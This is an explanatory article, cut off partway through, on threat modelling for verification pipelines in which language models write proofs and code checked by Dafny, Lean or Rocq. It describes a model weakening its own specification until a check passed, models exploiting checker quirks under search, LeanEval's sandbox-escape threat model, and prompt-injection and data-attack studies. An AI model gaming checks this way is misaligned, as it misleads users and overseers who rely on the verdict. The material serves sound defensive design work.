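# Threat modelling for verification pipelines that use language models

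## What a verification pipeline does and what its verdict claims

A verification pipeline is software that checks a piece of work and accepts it only if the check succeeds. In a growing number of these pipelines, a language model produces the work, which may be a proof, a program, a patch to existing code, a formal specification or a factual claim. The work the model proposes is called the *candidate*. The *checker* is the component whose result decides acceptance (many papers call it the "verifier"). The *harness* is the ordinary code that starts the checker, reads its result and records a *verdict* of pass, reject or inconclusive.

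Threat modelling is a practice from security engineering. Before relying on a system, its builders list what they need to protect, who can influence each input, and how a bad outcome could arise. For a verification pipeline, the bad outcome is passing incorrect work. A deliberate trick can cause this, but so can a timeout that the harness handles incorrectly.

These pipelines are appealing largely because they can save human effort. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the human effort behind the verified seL4 microkernel at 22 person-years, and behind the proofs for the CompCert compiler at six. The paper's own system, AutoRocq, uses a language model to write proofs for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). It proved 198 of 641 statements drawn from C programs, taking an average of 21 seconds per success. AutoRocq ran on GPT-4.1, which is several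 generations old, so the success rate is a poor guide to what models can do now.

### A running example: the largest number in a list

Suppose a user asks a pipeline, in English, to write and verify a Dafny function that returns the largest number in a list. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny program includes a formal statement of what its code must do, and the verifier tries to prove that the code does it for every permitted input. The program below would answer the request. It is adapted from *maximum.dfy*, a test file in Debian's Dafny package.

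```dafny
method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= m
{
  m := s[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < |s|
    invariant 1 <= n <= |s|
    invariant m in s
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> s[k] <= m
  {
    if s[n] > m { m := s[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, here that the list has at least one element. The caller must satisfy it, so Dafny reports a violation at the call and not inside the method, as LEAP at Chapman explain in their teaching notes. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the method must satisfy. Under the first, the result must be in the list, and under the second, no element may be greater than the result. Together the `requires` and `ensures` lines form the *specification*, the formal statement that the checker compares the candidate against.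 The `invariant` lines are facts that hold before and after each iteration of the loop, and the verifier needs them as intermediate steps in its proof.

The Debian file also contains a short lemma showing that any two numbers that meet both postconditions are equal, so the specification allows only one answer. Without `m in s`, a program could also return any number larger than every element. If a method has no `ensures` clause, Dafny defaults to `ensures true`, which every method meets (see the manual's chapter *Specifications*).

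### From the request to the report

A pipeline handling this request would go through roughly these steps:

1. The user states a requirement in words. The English sentence leaves some things open, such as what should happen with an empty list.
2. A person or the model turns the requirement into a specification. Here the `requires` line settles the empty list by excluding it, a choice the user never made.
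3. The model writes the candidate: the loop and its invariants.
4. The harness runs Dafny on the specification and the candidate together.
5. If Dafny reports an error, the harness sends the message back to the model, which revises the candidate. This repeats until the check succeeds or the harness reaches a limit on attempts.
6. The harness records a verdict.
7. The user receives a report, often as short as the word "verified".

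Danial and Khan (2026), in *TrustedCode*, describe a working loop of this kind for Python. The model (Claude Sonnet 4) adds type annotations to a Python function, then translates it into WhyML, the input language of the Why3 verification platform, and writes the specification as part of the translation. The harness runs Why3 with the Alt-Ergo solver. After an error, the model gets the full error log, the Python code and its last WhyML version, and tries again, up to ten times. If the solver produces no error, the harness sets a success flag. In tests on ten functions, those with only if-else statements took 1.5 attempts on average, those with for-loops took 4, and those with while-loops took 5.5. Bubble sort never passed verification.

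The details of the repair loop affect what its success flag can mean, because the model writes both the specification and the program and can change both in each round. Danial and Khan found that the model fell back on the simplest specification when it could not prove a complex postcondition. For a function that sums an array, the version that finally passed, on the tenth attempt, had replaced the original loop with a recursive definition. Why3's proof applies to that WhyML text and does not establish that the Python function behaves the same way.

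### Four kinds of checker

The strongest checker in common use is a *proof kernel*, the small part of a proof assistant that checks each completed proof. Lean is a proof assistant that later examples use, and a Lean theorem looks like this:

```lean
theorem same_largest (a b : Int) (h1 : a ≤ b) (h2 : b ≤ a) : a = b :=
  Int.le_antisymm h1 h2
```

The statement, everything before `:=`, is that two integers are equal if each is at most the other. (This is the core of the uniqueness lemma above, since two largest elements of one list must each be at most the other.) The proof follows `:=`. Most proofs are far longer, and authors build them with *tactics*, programs that search for proof steps. Lean translates every proof into a minimal language, and the kernel checks the translation. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, isolating a small kernel is meant to make the system more trustworthy,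 since the kernel should reject any bad proof that a bug in a tactic produces.

A proof may also rest on *axioms*, statements that the system accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, but an author can declare more. The placeholder `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, also becomes an axiom. These *escape hatches* let an author assume a fact instead of proving it. A kernel pass therefore establishes that the formal statement follows from whatever definitions and axioms are in force.

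Dafny relies on a *solver* instead. The verifier translates the program into an intermediate language, Boogie, and generates the logical conditions to check from the Boogie code, according to Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification* course. For `Largest`, the main conditions are that the invariants hold when the loop starts, that each iteration preserves them, and that they imply the postconditions once the loop ends. The last is easy to follow by hand. When the loop ends, `n` is no longer less than `|s|`, and the first invariant keeps it from being greater, so `n` equals `|s|` and the third invariant becomes the second postcondition. An external solver, Z3, then looks for values that would make a condition false. If it proves there are none, the condition holds, but it may also give up or run out of time.

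A pass from Dafny covers every input that the precondition allows, far more than any test run can cover. Like a kernel pass, it does not show that the specification is the right one. Dafny's official guide describes a proof that the code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!" A Dafny pass also depends on more software than a kernel pass does, because in ordinary use no small kernel re-checks the solver's answer. Tu and colleagues cite "occasional correctness issues" in automated provers as one reason developers of sophisticated verified systems have preferred interactive proof assistants.

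*Tests* run the candidate on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. A pass establishes that the candidate gave acceptable results on those inputs in the test environment. A version of `Largest` that always returns the first element passes a test on the list 3, 1, 2 but fails on 1, 3, so the value of a pass depends on who chose the inputs and how. One advantage of tests over a proof about source code is that they exercise the program as it actually runs.

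A *language-model judge* reads the candidate, usually with instructions or a scoring guide, and returns a verdict. It can assess requirements that nobody has formalised, such as whether an explanation is clear or a summary is faithful. A pass establishes only that this model, given this prompt, returned an approving answer. No theorem guarantees that the verdict is correct, so its value as evidence depends on the judge's measured error rates.

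### What can make a pass wrong

A *false pass* is a pass given to a candidate that does not meet the requirement, meaning what the user needed. A *false reject* is a rejection of a candidate that does meet the requirement. Logicians use two narrower terms, calling a checker *sound* if everything it passes meets the specification, and *complete* if it passes everything that meets the specification.

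The gap between the two pairs of terms is easiest to see with sets. For a fixed specification, let P be the candidates that the pipeline passes, S those that meet the specification, and R those that meet the requirement. Soundness means P ⊆ S and completeness means S ⊆ P. A false pass is a member of P that lies outside R, and there are two ways for this to happen:

P \ R ⊆ (P \ S) ∪ (S \ R)

A false pass occurs when the candidate fails the specification but the pipeline passes it anyway, or when the candidate meets a specification that demands too little. Soundness rules out only the first kind, so a perfectly sound checker can still issue any number of false passes if its specification is too weak.

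Incompleteness is a milder but constant problem. Without the line `invariant m in s`, `Largest` still returns the right number, but Dafny can no longer prove the first postcondition. If the harness records a reject, it is a false reject. When a solver runs out of time, as Alt-Ergo did on bubble sort, the accurate verdict is "inconclusive", because the checker has established nothing either way.

The *trusted computing base* is the set of components that must work correctly for a pass to be reliable. In the running example, it includes Dafny's translation into Boogie, Boogie itself, Z3, the harness, and the operating system and hardware under them. If the claim is about the program the user will run, it also includes Dafny's compiler and supporting libraries. The Dafny reference manual describes a compiler that produces C#, Java, JavaScript, Go or C++ code, leaves out the specifications, and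 depends on a supporting library in each language. A mistake in the compiler or a library can break a program whose source Dafny verified correctly.

The model is not on that list, and a good design keeps it off, but its output still has to enter the system. A *trust boundary* is the point where data passes from an untrusted party or component to a trusted one. In the running example, one trust boundary is where the harness receives the model's Dafny file.

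### Fail-closed and fail-open

Checkers can crash, time out or fail to start. In a *fail-closed* pipeline, any error, gap or doubt prevents a pass. A *fail-open* pipeline passes the candidate in at least some of those cases, by design or by neglect.

The idea comes from access control. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, including "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Saltzer had published much the same argument in a 1974 paper on the Multics operating system. Under this principle, a system denies access by default and identifies the conditions for granting it. Portland State University's *Access Control and Authorization* course, for instance, uses the modern wording for this principle when it teaches that a list of permitted users "fails closed".

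Saltzer and Schroeder's main argument was that people notice wrongful refusals more readily than wrongful access. A flaw in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon complains about, while a flaw in a mechanism that looks for reasons to refuse tends to allow improper access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Almost the same argument applies to verification. A user whose correct program is rejected will look into it, but a user whose program wrongly passes has no reason to.

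The difference can come down to one line of a harness. Suppose the harness records a pass unless it finds an error message in Dafny's output. If Dafny never starts, there is no error message, and the candidate passes. A harness that requires a positive result for `Largest` would not record a pass. As Danial and Khan describe it, the success flag in TrustedCode follows the first pattern, since it depends on the absence of an error. Their code may well do more than they describe, but what they describe would not satisfy a fail-closed standard. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this class of fault "failing open" and traces it to a wish to "fail functional", meaning to keep things running and support costs low.

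Massacci raises a reasonable objection to the principle in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, arguing that refusing access may no longer be a sufficient rule in cars, aircraft and connected devices, where a refusal can itself do harm. A verification pipeline could face a similar problem if it held up an urgent security patch because a solver had timed out. But a person can still decide to deploy the patch without a pass and record it as unverified, so the pass keeps its meaning.

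### The claim that a trusted kernel makes the model harmless

Much of the confidence in model-written proofs comes from an argument that Tu and colleagues state. They acknowledge that relying on an untrusted model to verify programs may seem off-putting, but argue that the certificate comes from Rocq's kernel, not the model. A certificate is a record that a separate, simpler program can recheck without trusting whoever produced it. They say every proof script that AutoRocq produces is trustworthy, because "any erroneous or misleading outputs from the LLMs will simply fail to be verified".

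This is largely right as a claim about proofs. The kernel's check does not depend on whether the model reasoned well, guessed, or failed repeatedly before finding the proof. In one of AutoRocq's worked examples, 48 of 59 attempted proof steps failed before the proof went through, but this does not weaken the finished proof. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "economy of mechanism" supports the same design. Errors in a protection mechanism do not show up in normal use, so people have to find them by inspection, which works only if the mechanism is small.

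Trusting a checked Lean proof requires trusting more than the kernel, although *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*, a LambdaClass company blog post, says that "the kernel is the only thing you need to trust". The Lean developers' reference manual places un-reviewed AI-generated proofs under "malicious" code, the category that calls for the strictest checking. The strictest procedure there uses a tool named comparator, which builds the proof in an isolated environment and compares the theorem with a statement that a trusted party wrote beforehand. Even then, the manual lists assumptions that remain: Lean's logic is sound, comparator's own code is correct, the isolation holds, no single bug affects every checker in use, and the trusted statement contains no human error. Comparator's documentation adds trust in the operating system and the hardware.

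In AutoRocq's pipeline, the kernel checks proofs of lemmas that Frama-C, a separate set of analysis tools, generates from annotated C code. It does not check the C program itself, so a kernel pass alone does not verify the software. A language model also proposes the loop invariants. Tu and colleagues screen these by testing, which they note can refute an invariant but cannot prove one. A wrong invariant should still be caught, because it generates its own lemma, which will have no proof. However, other lemmas from the same program may assume the invariant, and the kernel will correctly accept their proofs. AutoRocq's total of 198 is therefore a count of lemmas rather than programs, since a program is proved only if all its lemmas are proved and Frama-C translated it faithfully.

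The claim therefore covers the formal statement, if the rest of the trusted computing base holds. In the running example it covers less, because Dafny's pass comes from a solver rather than a kernel. Even a kernel would not catch the error if the model wrote the specification of `Largest` and left out `m in s`. The proof could be valid and the function could still return a number that is not in the list.

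## Listing what must be protected and who controls each input

No checker will report gaps such as the missing `m in s`, so a pipeline's builders have to look for them themselves. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by security practitioners, reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the system is, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough.

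### The procedure

For a verification pipeline, the four questions turn into these steps:

1. Draw the data flow, with every component, every piece of data that passes between components, and every trust boundary. A University of Wisconsin–Madison course chapter gives much the same list and adds the system's users.
2. List the assets, meaning anything that loses its value if the wrong person changes it, reads it or uses it up.
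3. Write one row for each input. The row records who controls the input, what goes wrong if it is false, and which check stands between it and the verdict.
4. Try the finished list on failures that have already happened, and add the rows that turn out to be missing.

The data flow for the running example looks like this:

```text
 user's request        documentation, search results
       |                           |
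       v                           v
 +-------------------------------------------+
 |              language model               |
 +-------------------------------------------+
       |                           ^
       | specification             | error
       | and candidate             | messages
 ======|====== trust boundary =====|==========
       v                           |
 +-------------------------------------------+      +-------------------+
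 |                  harness                  | <--> | Dafny, Boogie, Z3 |
 +-------------------------------------------+      +-------------------+
       |
       v
 verdict and log  -->  report to the user
```

Everything that crosses the trust boundary, drawn as a double line, needs a row in the table. According to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*, a system may have to treat such data as untrusted and then validate or block it. Some inputs cross before the pipeline starts, for example when someone downloads Dafny and Z3 or writes the configuration file that sets their time limits.

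The input table in Apache Magpie (2026), a framework of AI-agent tools that open-source maintainers run on their own workstations, is a good model for step 3. It lists twelve classes of input, with who controls each one, how far to trust it, which components read it and what the claim is based on. One row covers responses from services such as GitHub. Magpie's maintainers trust that such a response came from the service, but they do not trust its content. Verification pipelines need the same distinction, because a log that certainly came from Dafny may still contain text that the model chose.

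The column for checks can easily end up listing controls that nobody has confirmed. Magpie's maintainers guard against this by tagging each claim as documented, confirmed by a maintainer, assumed, or inferred from the code. They don't allow anyone to dismiss a vulnerability report based on an assumed or inferred claim.

Some rows will have no check. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, deals with this by naming each unproved assumption. His framework uses Lean to check the structured steps around a language model. Of its 46 audited declarations, 17 depend on no axioms, and the other 29 depend only on Lean's standard axioms and on assumptions he has declared and sorted into tiers. The last tier holds five assumptions about the output of models and people, such as a judgement that one sentence paraphrases another. A user can see each named assumption and refuse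 to rely on it, though Koomullil acknowledges that naming an assumption does not make it true.

Step 4 checks whether the work was good enough. Magpie's maintainers tested their draft blind on about 40 past issues, code changes and scanner alerts. They had to narrow three of their claims before the model stopped dismissing problems that the project had fixed.

Koomullil injected unsafe file operations into an agent's proposals and measured how many a harness with Lean-checked conditions would block. The harness blocked 67%, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns and his target of 95%. He says it missed the rest because the conditions he had written did not cover them, and that he could see from the log which clauses to extend. A threat list can be incomplete in the same way, so it deserves little confidence until someone has tested it on real failures.

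### The assets

Most verification pipelines have the same eight assets.

| Asset | What must hold | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | It stays what the user asked for | The pipeline solves an easier problem |
| Specification | Nobody changes it without approval | The model weakens it until the candidate passes |
| Held-out tests | They are correct, and the model never sees them | The model fits the candidate to the tests |
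| Checker and its versions | The program that runs is the one the operators chose | A faulty or altered checker accepts wrong work |
| Verdict | Only the harness can write it | A candidate passes without any check |
| Logs | They are complete, and candidates cannot alter them | Nobody can trace a false pass or withdraw it |
| Credentials | Neither the model nor a candidate can read them | An attacker uses them to change the other assets |
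| Compute budget | No single user or candidate can exhaust it | Checks time out, and operators feel pressure to skip them |

For most of these assets, the danger is that someone changes them, but reading held-out tests or credentials is enough to do damage. Operators can reverse an unauthorised change to a test, but once a test has appeared in a prompt, they have to write a new one.

In a fail-closed pipeline, exhausting the compute budget delays verdicts but does not cause a false pass. Usage limits still help. LeanEval, a public benchmark on which AI systems prove mathematical theorems in Lean, allows each account four active submissions at a time, according to LeanEval's *Submit*. If someone resubmits identical work, the service returns the original receipt without rerunning the check.

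LeanEval also records the exact version of each submission and stores an encrypted copy before evaluation starts, and it may keep that copy even if the submission fails. If a pipeline logs only successes, nobody can tell from the log whether a submission passed on the first attempt or the five-hundredth, and a pass after hundreds of failures gives more reason to suspect a flaw in the checker.

### Four sources of a wrong input

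Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that how to validate a proof depends on who wrote it: the reader, someone the reader trusts, or someone trying to trick the reader. Language models do not fit neatly into any of these groups, since they can produce misleading proofs without trying to trick anyone. It helps to separate ordinary model errors, models optimized against the checker through training or search, hostile outsiders, and changed dependencies.

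A model's honest mistakes are the easiest to handle. A mistake such as a wrong loop bound isn't chosen to exploit the checker's weak points, so a rare flaw in the checker seldom matters. According to Lean's reference manual, the check marks in the editor are sufficient for everyday work, provided that whoever wrote the imported libraries was also honest and careful. Errors in the specification are the exception, because a person or a separate check has to compare the specification with the request.

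The risk is higher when something selects candidates because they pass, as training does if it rewards passes and a harness does if it retries until an attempt succeeds. A flaw that would almost never affect a single proof can then turn up after thousands of attempts, even though nobody looked for it. The shift to simpler specifications in TrustedCode's repair loop was a mild form of this.

Rute (2025) warned in the Lean community's chat archive that an AI system might exploit quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look believable. The exploit could be as simple as "some inconsistent variables put before the theorem" or as advanced as a real soundness bug. He added that this had been rare so far, but that was one person's impression in December 2025 and is weak evidence about newer models under heavier search.

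For this source, the harness restricts what the search can exploit. It fixes the specification before the first attempt, limits and logs the attempts, and keeps at least one check whose results never go back to the model.

A hostile outsider may know how the pipeline works and may be after the machine, the credentials or someone else's private work rather than the proof. Lean's reference manual warns that proof-building code can perform arbitrary actions when it runs, and that after a determined attacker has compromised the system, "no further meaningful checks are possible". The pipeline therefore has to isolate this code before checking the proof. The outsider can also reach the model through a web page or a bug report, so Magpie's maintainers do not accept a claim of identity in a message as authority to give instructions.

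One way to protect against outsiders is to assume nothing about the model's behaviour. *PerMIT* (2026) does this in a design for the long-term memory of AI agents, with theorems checked in Lean. In its threat model, the attacker controls the number and content of all tool outputs, everything pasted into the system, and the candidates and summaries from a quarantined model that reads untrusted text. The main model may be any function of what it has seen and done, plus random choices.

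A changed dependency can cause problems even when everyone involved is honest. A new version of Z3 might handle a condition differently, or a package update might change one of Dafny's default settings. Some changes are easy to notice. According to the June 2026 version of *Lean Eval*, the LeanEval benchmark's README, a run stops with an incompatible-file error when two of the benchmark's tools come from different Lean versions. Other changes produce no error, so operators need to pin exact versions and rerun a set of known wrong candidates after each update. However, a pipeline that stays on an old release also keeps that release's bugs.

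Designers need to separate the sources to decide which guards to build, because different sources need different guards. A sandbox doesn't protect against a bug in a new version of Z3, and pinning the version of Z3 doesn't help against a model that has found a gap in the specification. Magpie's threat model lists a steered agent, a hostile repository and a compromised distribution source as separate adversaries. A guard at a boundary doesn't need to distinguish the sources. Magpie's command guard is designed to treat "an injected instruction and an honest mistake" alike, since a dangerous command is dangerous whoever caused it.

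### LeanEval's threat model

LeanEval is a useful case because it relies heavily on a single automatic verdict. According to LeanEval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a solution only has to be correct and pass comparator, the tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement. The result goes on a public leaderboard, so a submitter has something to gain from a false pass.

LeanEval's 2026 security document defines the adversary narrowly, as a submitter who controls `Submission.lean` and any files in the `Submission` folder. The adversary succeeds if submitted code escapes the sandbox, or if comparator accepts a solution that does not prove the stated theorem. A separate document covers submission intake, access tokens and confidentiality.

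The submitter does not control these files, which the harness takes from a clean copy for every run:

- `Challenge.lean` contains the theorem to prove. A benchmark author writes it and reviewers approve it.
- `Solution.lean` restates the theorem and proves it by pointing to the submitter's proof. The benchmark's own tools generate it.
- `config.json` lists the theorem names and the permitted axioms.
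- `lakefile.toml` and `lean-toolchain` contain the build settings and the Lean version.
- `WorkspaceTest.lean` starts comparator.

The harness ignores a submission's own version of any of these files. This is safer than inspecting that version for harmful changes, because an inspection can miss one.

The document also has a table of the 18 steps in an evaluation, and for each step it answers one question: does Lean process the submitted code here? Lean can run code while it processes a file, so every "yes" marks a point where an attacker's code might act. Only one step has a "yes". In condensed form, the table looks like this:

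| Steps | Number | Where they run | Lean processes the submission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the benchmark, build comparator and the export tool | 4 | Host machine | No |
| Unpack the submission as plain data, copy in the permitted files, link shared packages | 3 | Host machine | No |
| Fetch dependencies | 2 | Host machine | No |
| Start the scoring program, the test program and comparator | 4 | Host machine | No |
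| Build and export the trusted theorem | 2 | Sandbox | No |
| Build the solution, which imports the submission | 1 | Sandbox | **Yes** |
| Export the built solution | 1 | Sandbox | No |
| Replay the exported proof in Lean's kernel | 1 | Host machine | No |

A "no" in this table means that the submitter's code does not run in that step, though the submitter may still influence it. For example, the kernel in the last row reads a proof that the submitter wrote, outside the sandbox. Lean's *Comparator* accepts this on the grounds that the worst outcome is a kernel that accepts a bad proof, which running the kernel in a separate process would not prevent.

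The table also became wrong in April 2026, when a code change broke the rule that the dependency steps must not build anything the user controls. The maintainers reversed the change in May. Someone has to check tables like this again whenever the code changes.

LeanEval's maintainers admit five weak points:

- The sandbox program, landrun, silently runs without a sandbox if the operating system lacks a feature it needs. This is fail-open behaviour, and the maintainers rely on a separate test before each evaluation to catch it.
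- Submitted code can write to the folder that holds the build output, and a later step reads from that folder. In principle, a leftover process could replace the output in between. When the maintainers tried this in May 2026, it failed because the sandbox refused to start any program except Lean. They warn that a future version of comparator might allow more programs.
- Several steps depend on a build command that does not run submitted code at present. A new version of the command could behave differently.
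- Some problems ask for a definition as well as a proof, and comparator checks only that the definition has the right type. If the problem's author has not pinned down its value, a trivial definition may pass.
- Only one kernel checks each proof, so a bug in that kernel could earn a submitter false credit.

The weak point about definitions is the most instructive for other pipelines, because exploiting it requires no attack on the software. In the comparator documentation's example, a solver must supply a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. The challenge's author hopes for "true" or "false", but the solver can return the Riemann hypothesis itself, which is trivially equivalent. A model running a heavy search could find this answer as easily as a dishonest person could. LeanEval has no automatic guard against this and relies on people to review each problem.

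Its maintainers have since changed much of the design. According to the current README (LeanEval's *Lean Eval*), bubblewrap has replaced landrun as the sandbox program, and every proof must pass a check by a second kernel, NanoDa, as well as Lean's own. The second kernel was worth adding, since the Lean Language Reference's notes on a 2026 release describe kernel bugs that could affect comparator's results unless a checker such as NanoDa also ran.

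Another change gives the submitter some control over the Lean version, which only the maintainers controlled in May. The service now supports two versions and reads the submission's `lean-toolchain` file to choose between them. Automated tests confirm that the problem statements compile under both versions, but they do not check that the statements mean the same thing under each. The risk is probably small, since the maintainers approved both versions and record the choice with each result. Still, the threat model's row for the Lean version should now list the submitter as sharing control with the maintainers.

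### The completed table for the running example

The table below applies the procedure to `Largest`. The design is fail-closed and adds two steps to the simple loop described earlier. A person approves the specification before the model writes any code, and the harness runs held-out tests on the compiled program.

LeanEval can keep its theorem in a file that the submitter never touches, but a Dafny program mixes the specification with the code. The harness therefore has to check the `requires` and `ensures` lines in every revision, and any definitions they use, against the approved text. Dafny also analyses a program without running it, so the candidate's code first runs during the tests, later than in LeanEval, and the tests are the step that needs a sandbox.

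No program can check the user's request, the specification, or the documents that the model reads, so these three rows depend on people or on limiting damage. The harness should not record a pass if the request or the specification lacks its required approval.

| Input | Who controls it | What goes wrong if it is false | What stands between it and the verdict | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
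| User's request | The user | Dafny proves the answer to a different question, for instance about empty lists | The user confirms a plain-language restatement, including the excluded cases | Honest error (by the user) |
| Specification | The model drafts it and a person approves it | Without `m in s`, the function can return a number that is not in the list | Human review, then a comparison with the approved text in every round | Model error, search |
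| Candidate: loop body | The model | The function returns the wrong number | Dafny's proof against the approved specification | Model error, search |
| Candidate: invariants | The model | Dafny cannot complete the proof, and a correct program may fail | Dafny proves each invariant before relying on it | Model error |
| Candidate: anything else in the file | The model, or an outsider whose text it copied | An escape hatch makes Dafny accept an unproved fact | The harness allows only a fixed list of language features | Search, outsider |
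| Held-out tests | The person who writes them | A wrong expected value fails good code or passes bad code, and a leaked test loses its value | Trial runs on right and wrong versions of `Largest`; the model sees neither the tests nor their results | Honest error (by the test writer), search |
| Tool output, such as documentation and search results | Whoever wrote the text | The model drafts a weak specification or follows planted instructions | No check on the text; human review and Dafny's proof limit the damage, and the model has no credentials | Outsider |
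| Checker messages sent to the model | Dafny, and the model through text in its own candidate | The model repairs the wrong thing or wastes attempts | No check on the text; the harness never takes its verdict from what the model makes of it | Model error, outsider |
| Checker result sent to the harness | The Dafny process, and any code that can interfere with it | The harness takes a crash or empty output for success | The harness requires a positive result for `Largest` in exactly the file it submitted | Changed dependency, outsider |
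| Dafny, Boogie and Z3 | Their developers and distributors | A bug or a new default setting lets a wrong program pass | Exact versions with checksums; known wrong programs must fail after every update | Changed dependency |
| Dafny's compiler and supporting libraries | Their developers and distributors | The program that runs differs from the source that Dafny verified | Held-out tests on the compiled program, in a sandbox | Changed dependency |
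| Harness settings | The operators | A short time limit blocks correct programs, and an option that skips proofs lets wrong ones pass | A second person reviews each change, and the log stores the settings with each verdict | Honest error (by an operator), outsider |
| Model version and prompt | The model's provider and the operators | Drafts get worse, and earlier measurements of error rates no longer apply | Dafny's proof does not depend on them; the operators measure error rates again after a change | Changed dependency |
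| Stored results from earlier runs | Anyone who can write to the store | An old pass gets attached to a new program | The harness reuses a result only if the specification, candidate, settings and tool versions all match | Changed dependency, outsider |

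## Tool output and checker messages as untrusted input

The table for `Largest` treats everything that comes back from Dafny as untrusted, both the messages that go to the model and the result that goes to the harness. That may seem odd, since Dafny is the component the pipeline relies on. But text that a tool returns is data of uncertain truth, and it can be wrong for several reasons:

- It may be out of date. According to *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), most work on tool-using agents takes each response as an accurate account of what happened, and leaves out responses that are missing, delayed or inconsistent with the system's actual state. A pipeline has this problem if the result for one revision of `Largest` arrives after the model has submitted the next.
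- The analysis behind it may be unsound.
- Someone may have altered it, or a fault may have cut it short.
- It may repeat text from the candidate or from the code under study, since error messages often quote names and source lines.

### Wrong facts and embedded instructions

An embedded instruction is text someone hides in data so that the model will act on it, such as a comment in a downloaded file with an instruction to delete a test. Hiding instructions this way is called *prompt injection*. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) lists affected products from Google, Microsoft, Slack, Anthropic and OpenAI.

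Incorrect tool output can mislead a model even if it contains no instructions. For example, a static analyser (a program that examines code without running it) might report that an index is always within bounds when it isn't. The model then continues its assigned task, relying on that false claim.

Defences against embedded instructions mostly don't remove false information. The defence in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) parses each tool result, checks its format and passes on only the data that the model needs. This would probably remove the order to delete a test, but it would keep the false report about the index, because the model called the tool to get that data.

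*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides what a model reads into instructions, trusted data that the tool generates itself (such as the sender of an email), and untrusted data that outsiders can write (such as the email's body). An instruction attack works when the model treats untrusted data as an instruction. If the model instead treats untrusted data as trusted, which the paper calls a data attack, it still does the user's task but relies on information supplied by the attacker. Data attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that held instruction attacks to at most 0.7%.

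Neither kind of attack covers a tool whose own data is false. All the text is where it belongs, so a defence that looks for misplaced text finds nothing. Zhang (2026) similarly concludes in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* that instruction-level defences do not apply to faulty detection tools, because those tools inject no instructions.

### How readily models accept wrong output

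Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models arithmetic problems and a tool for running code, then changed the numbers in the tool's output. On average, the models gave the corrupted number as their answer in 35.5% of cases, and in 24.5% of cases when it was off by more than a factor of two. The rate was only slightly lower, at 33.5%, on problems that the same models got right without the tool.

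Six of the 14 models adopted 40.2% of corrupted numbers that came through a tool call, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways. Most of the 14 models were small or mid-sized, but in a smaller test with web search, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 also adopted roughly half of the false answers.

Models often notice a conflict but adopt the corrupted output anyway. Two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted a corrupted number. Across the search and code tasks, only 4.2% of answers with corrupted content included a warning to the user. When Yang and colleagues instructed models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, adoption fell from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search. The instruction is useful but far too weak to protect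 a verdict.

Models handle obvious tool failures better than hidden ones. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected nine kinds of fault into 2,100 runs with four models. When a tool returned a truncated but plausible result, 38.3% of runs ended with a confident wrong answer. In one example, the agent reported a total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750 because it received only half the rows. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended with a confident wrong answer and 78.1% with an honest report of failure. A checker that crashes with a clear error is therefore safer than one that returns half a log. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that benefited from reliable tools did worse with persistently misleading tools than with no feedback.

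### Alarms and assurances

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models examine a tool's output equally closely when it reports that something is wrong and when it reports that something is fine.

The models had to decide whether a C or C++ function contained a security vulnerability. The functions came from PrimeVul, a public dataset that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version. Liu and Gao wrote a static analyser that lists, for each sensitive operation, which conditions are sure to hold there and which the function does not guarantee. They then had models audit the same function under up to six conditions:

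1. no notes from the analyser
2. all of its notes, which were true
3. only the true notes about the operations that the repair affected
4. only true notes about other operations
5. for vulnerable versions, a false *assurance* that the missing check exists
6. for repaired versions, a false *alarm* that the added check is missing

The study mainly compares false notes with true notes about the same operations, so that only their truth differs. A careful reader could refute every false note from the function itself. One assurance, for example, cited a check on a line that contained only a return statement. The study covers 916 pairs of functions, 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

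True notes raised accuracy by only about two points, but false assurances did substantial harm. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False alarms instead raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%. It searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed 80% of the false alarms in its written answers, but only 28% of the false assurances.

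Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, because a false alarm cannot push a model further if it already flags nearly every function. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far false notes move verdicts towards their own claim:

Δ(assurance) = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

Δ(alarm) = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

A = Δ(assurance) − Δ(alarm)

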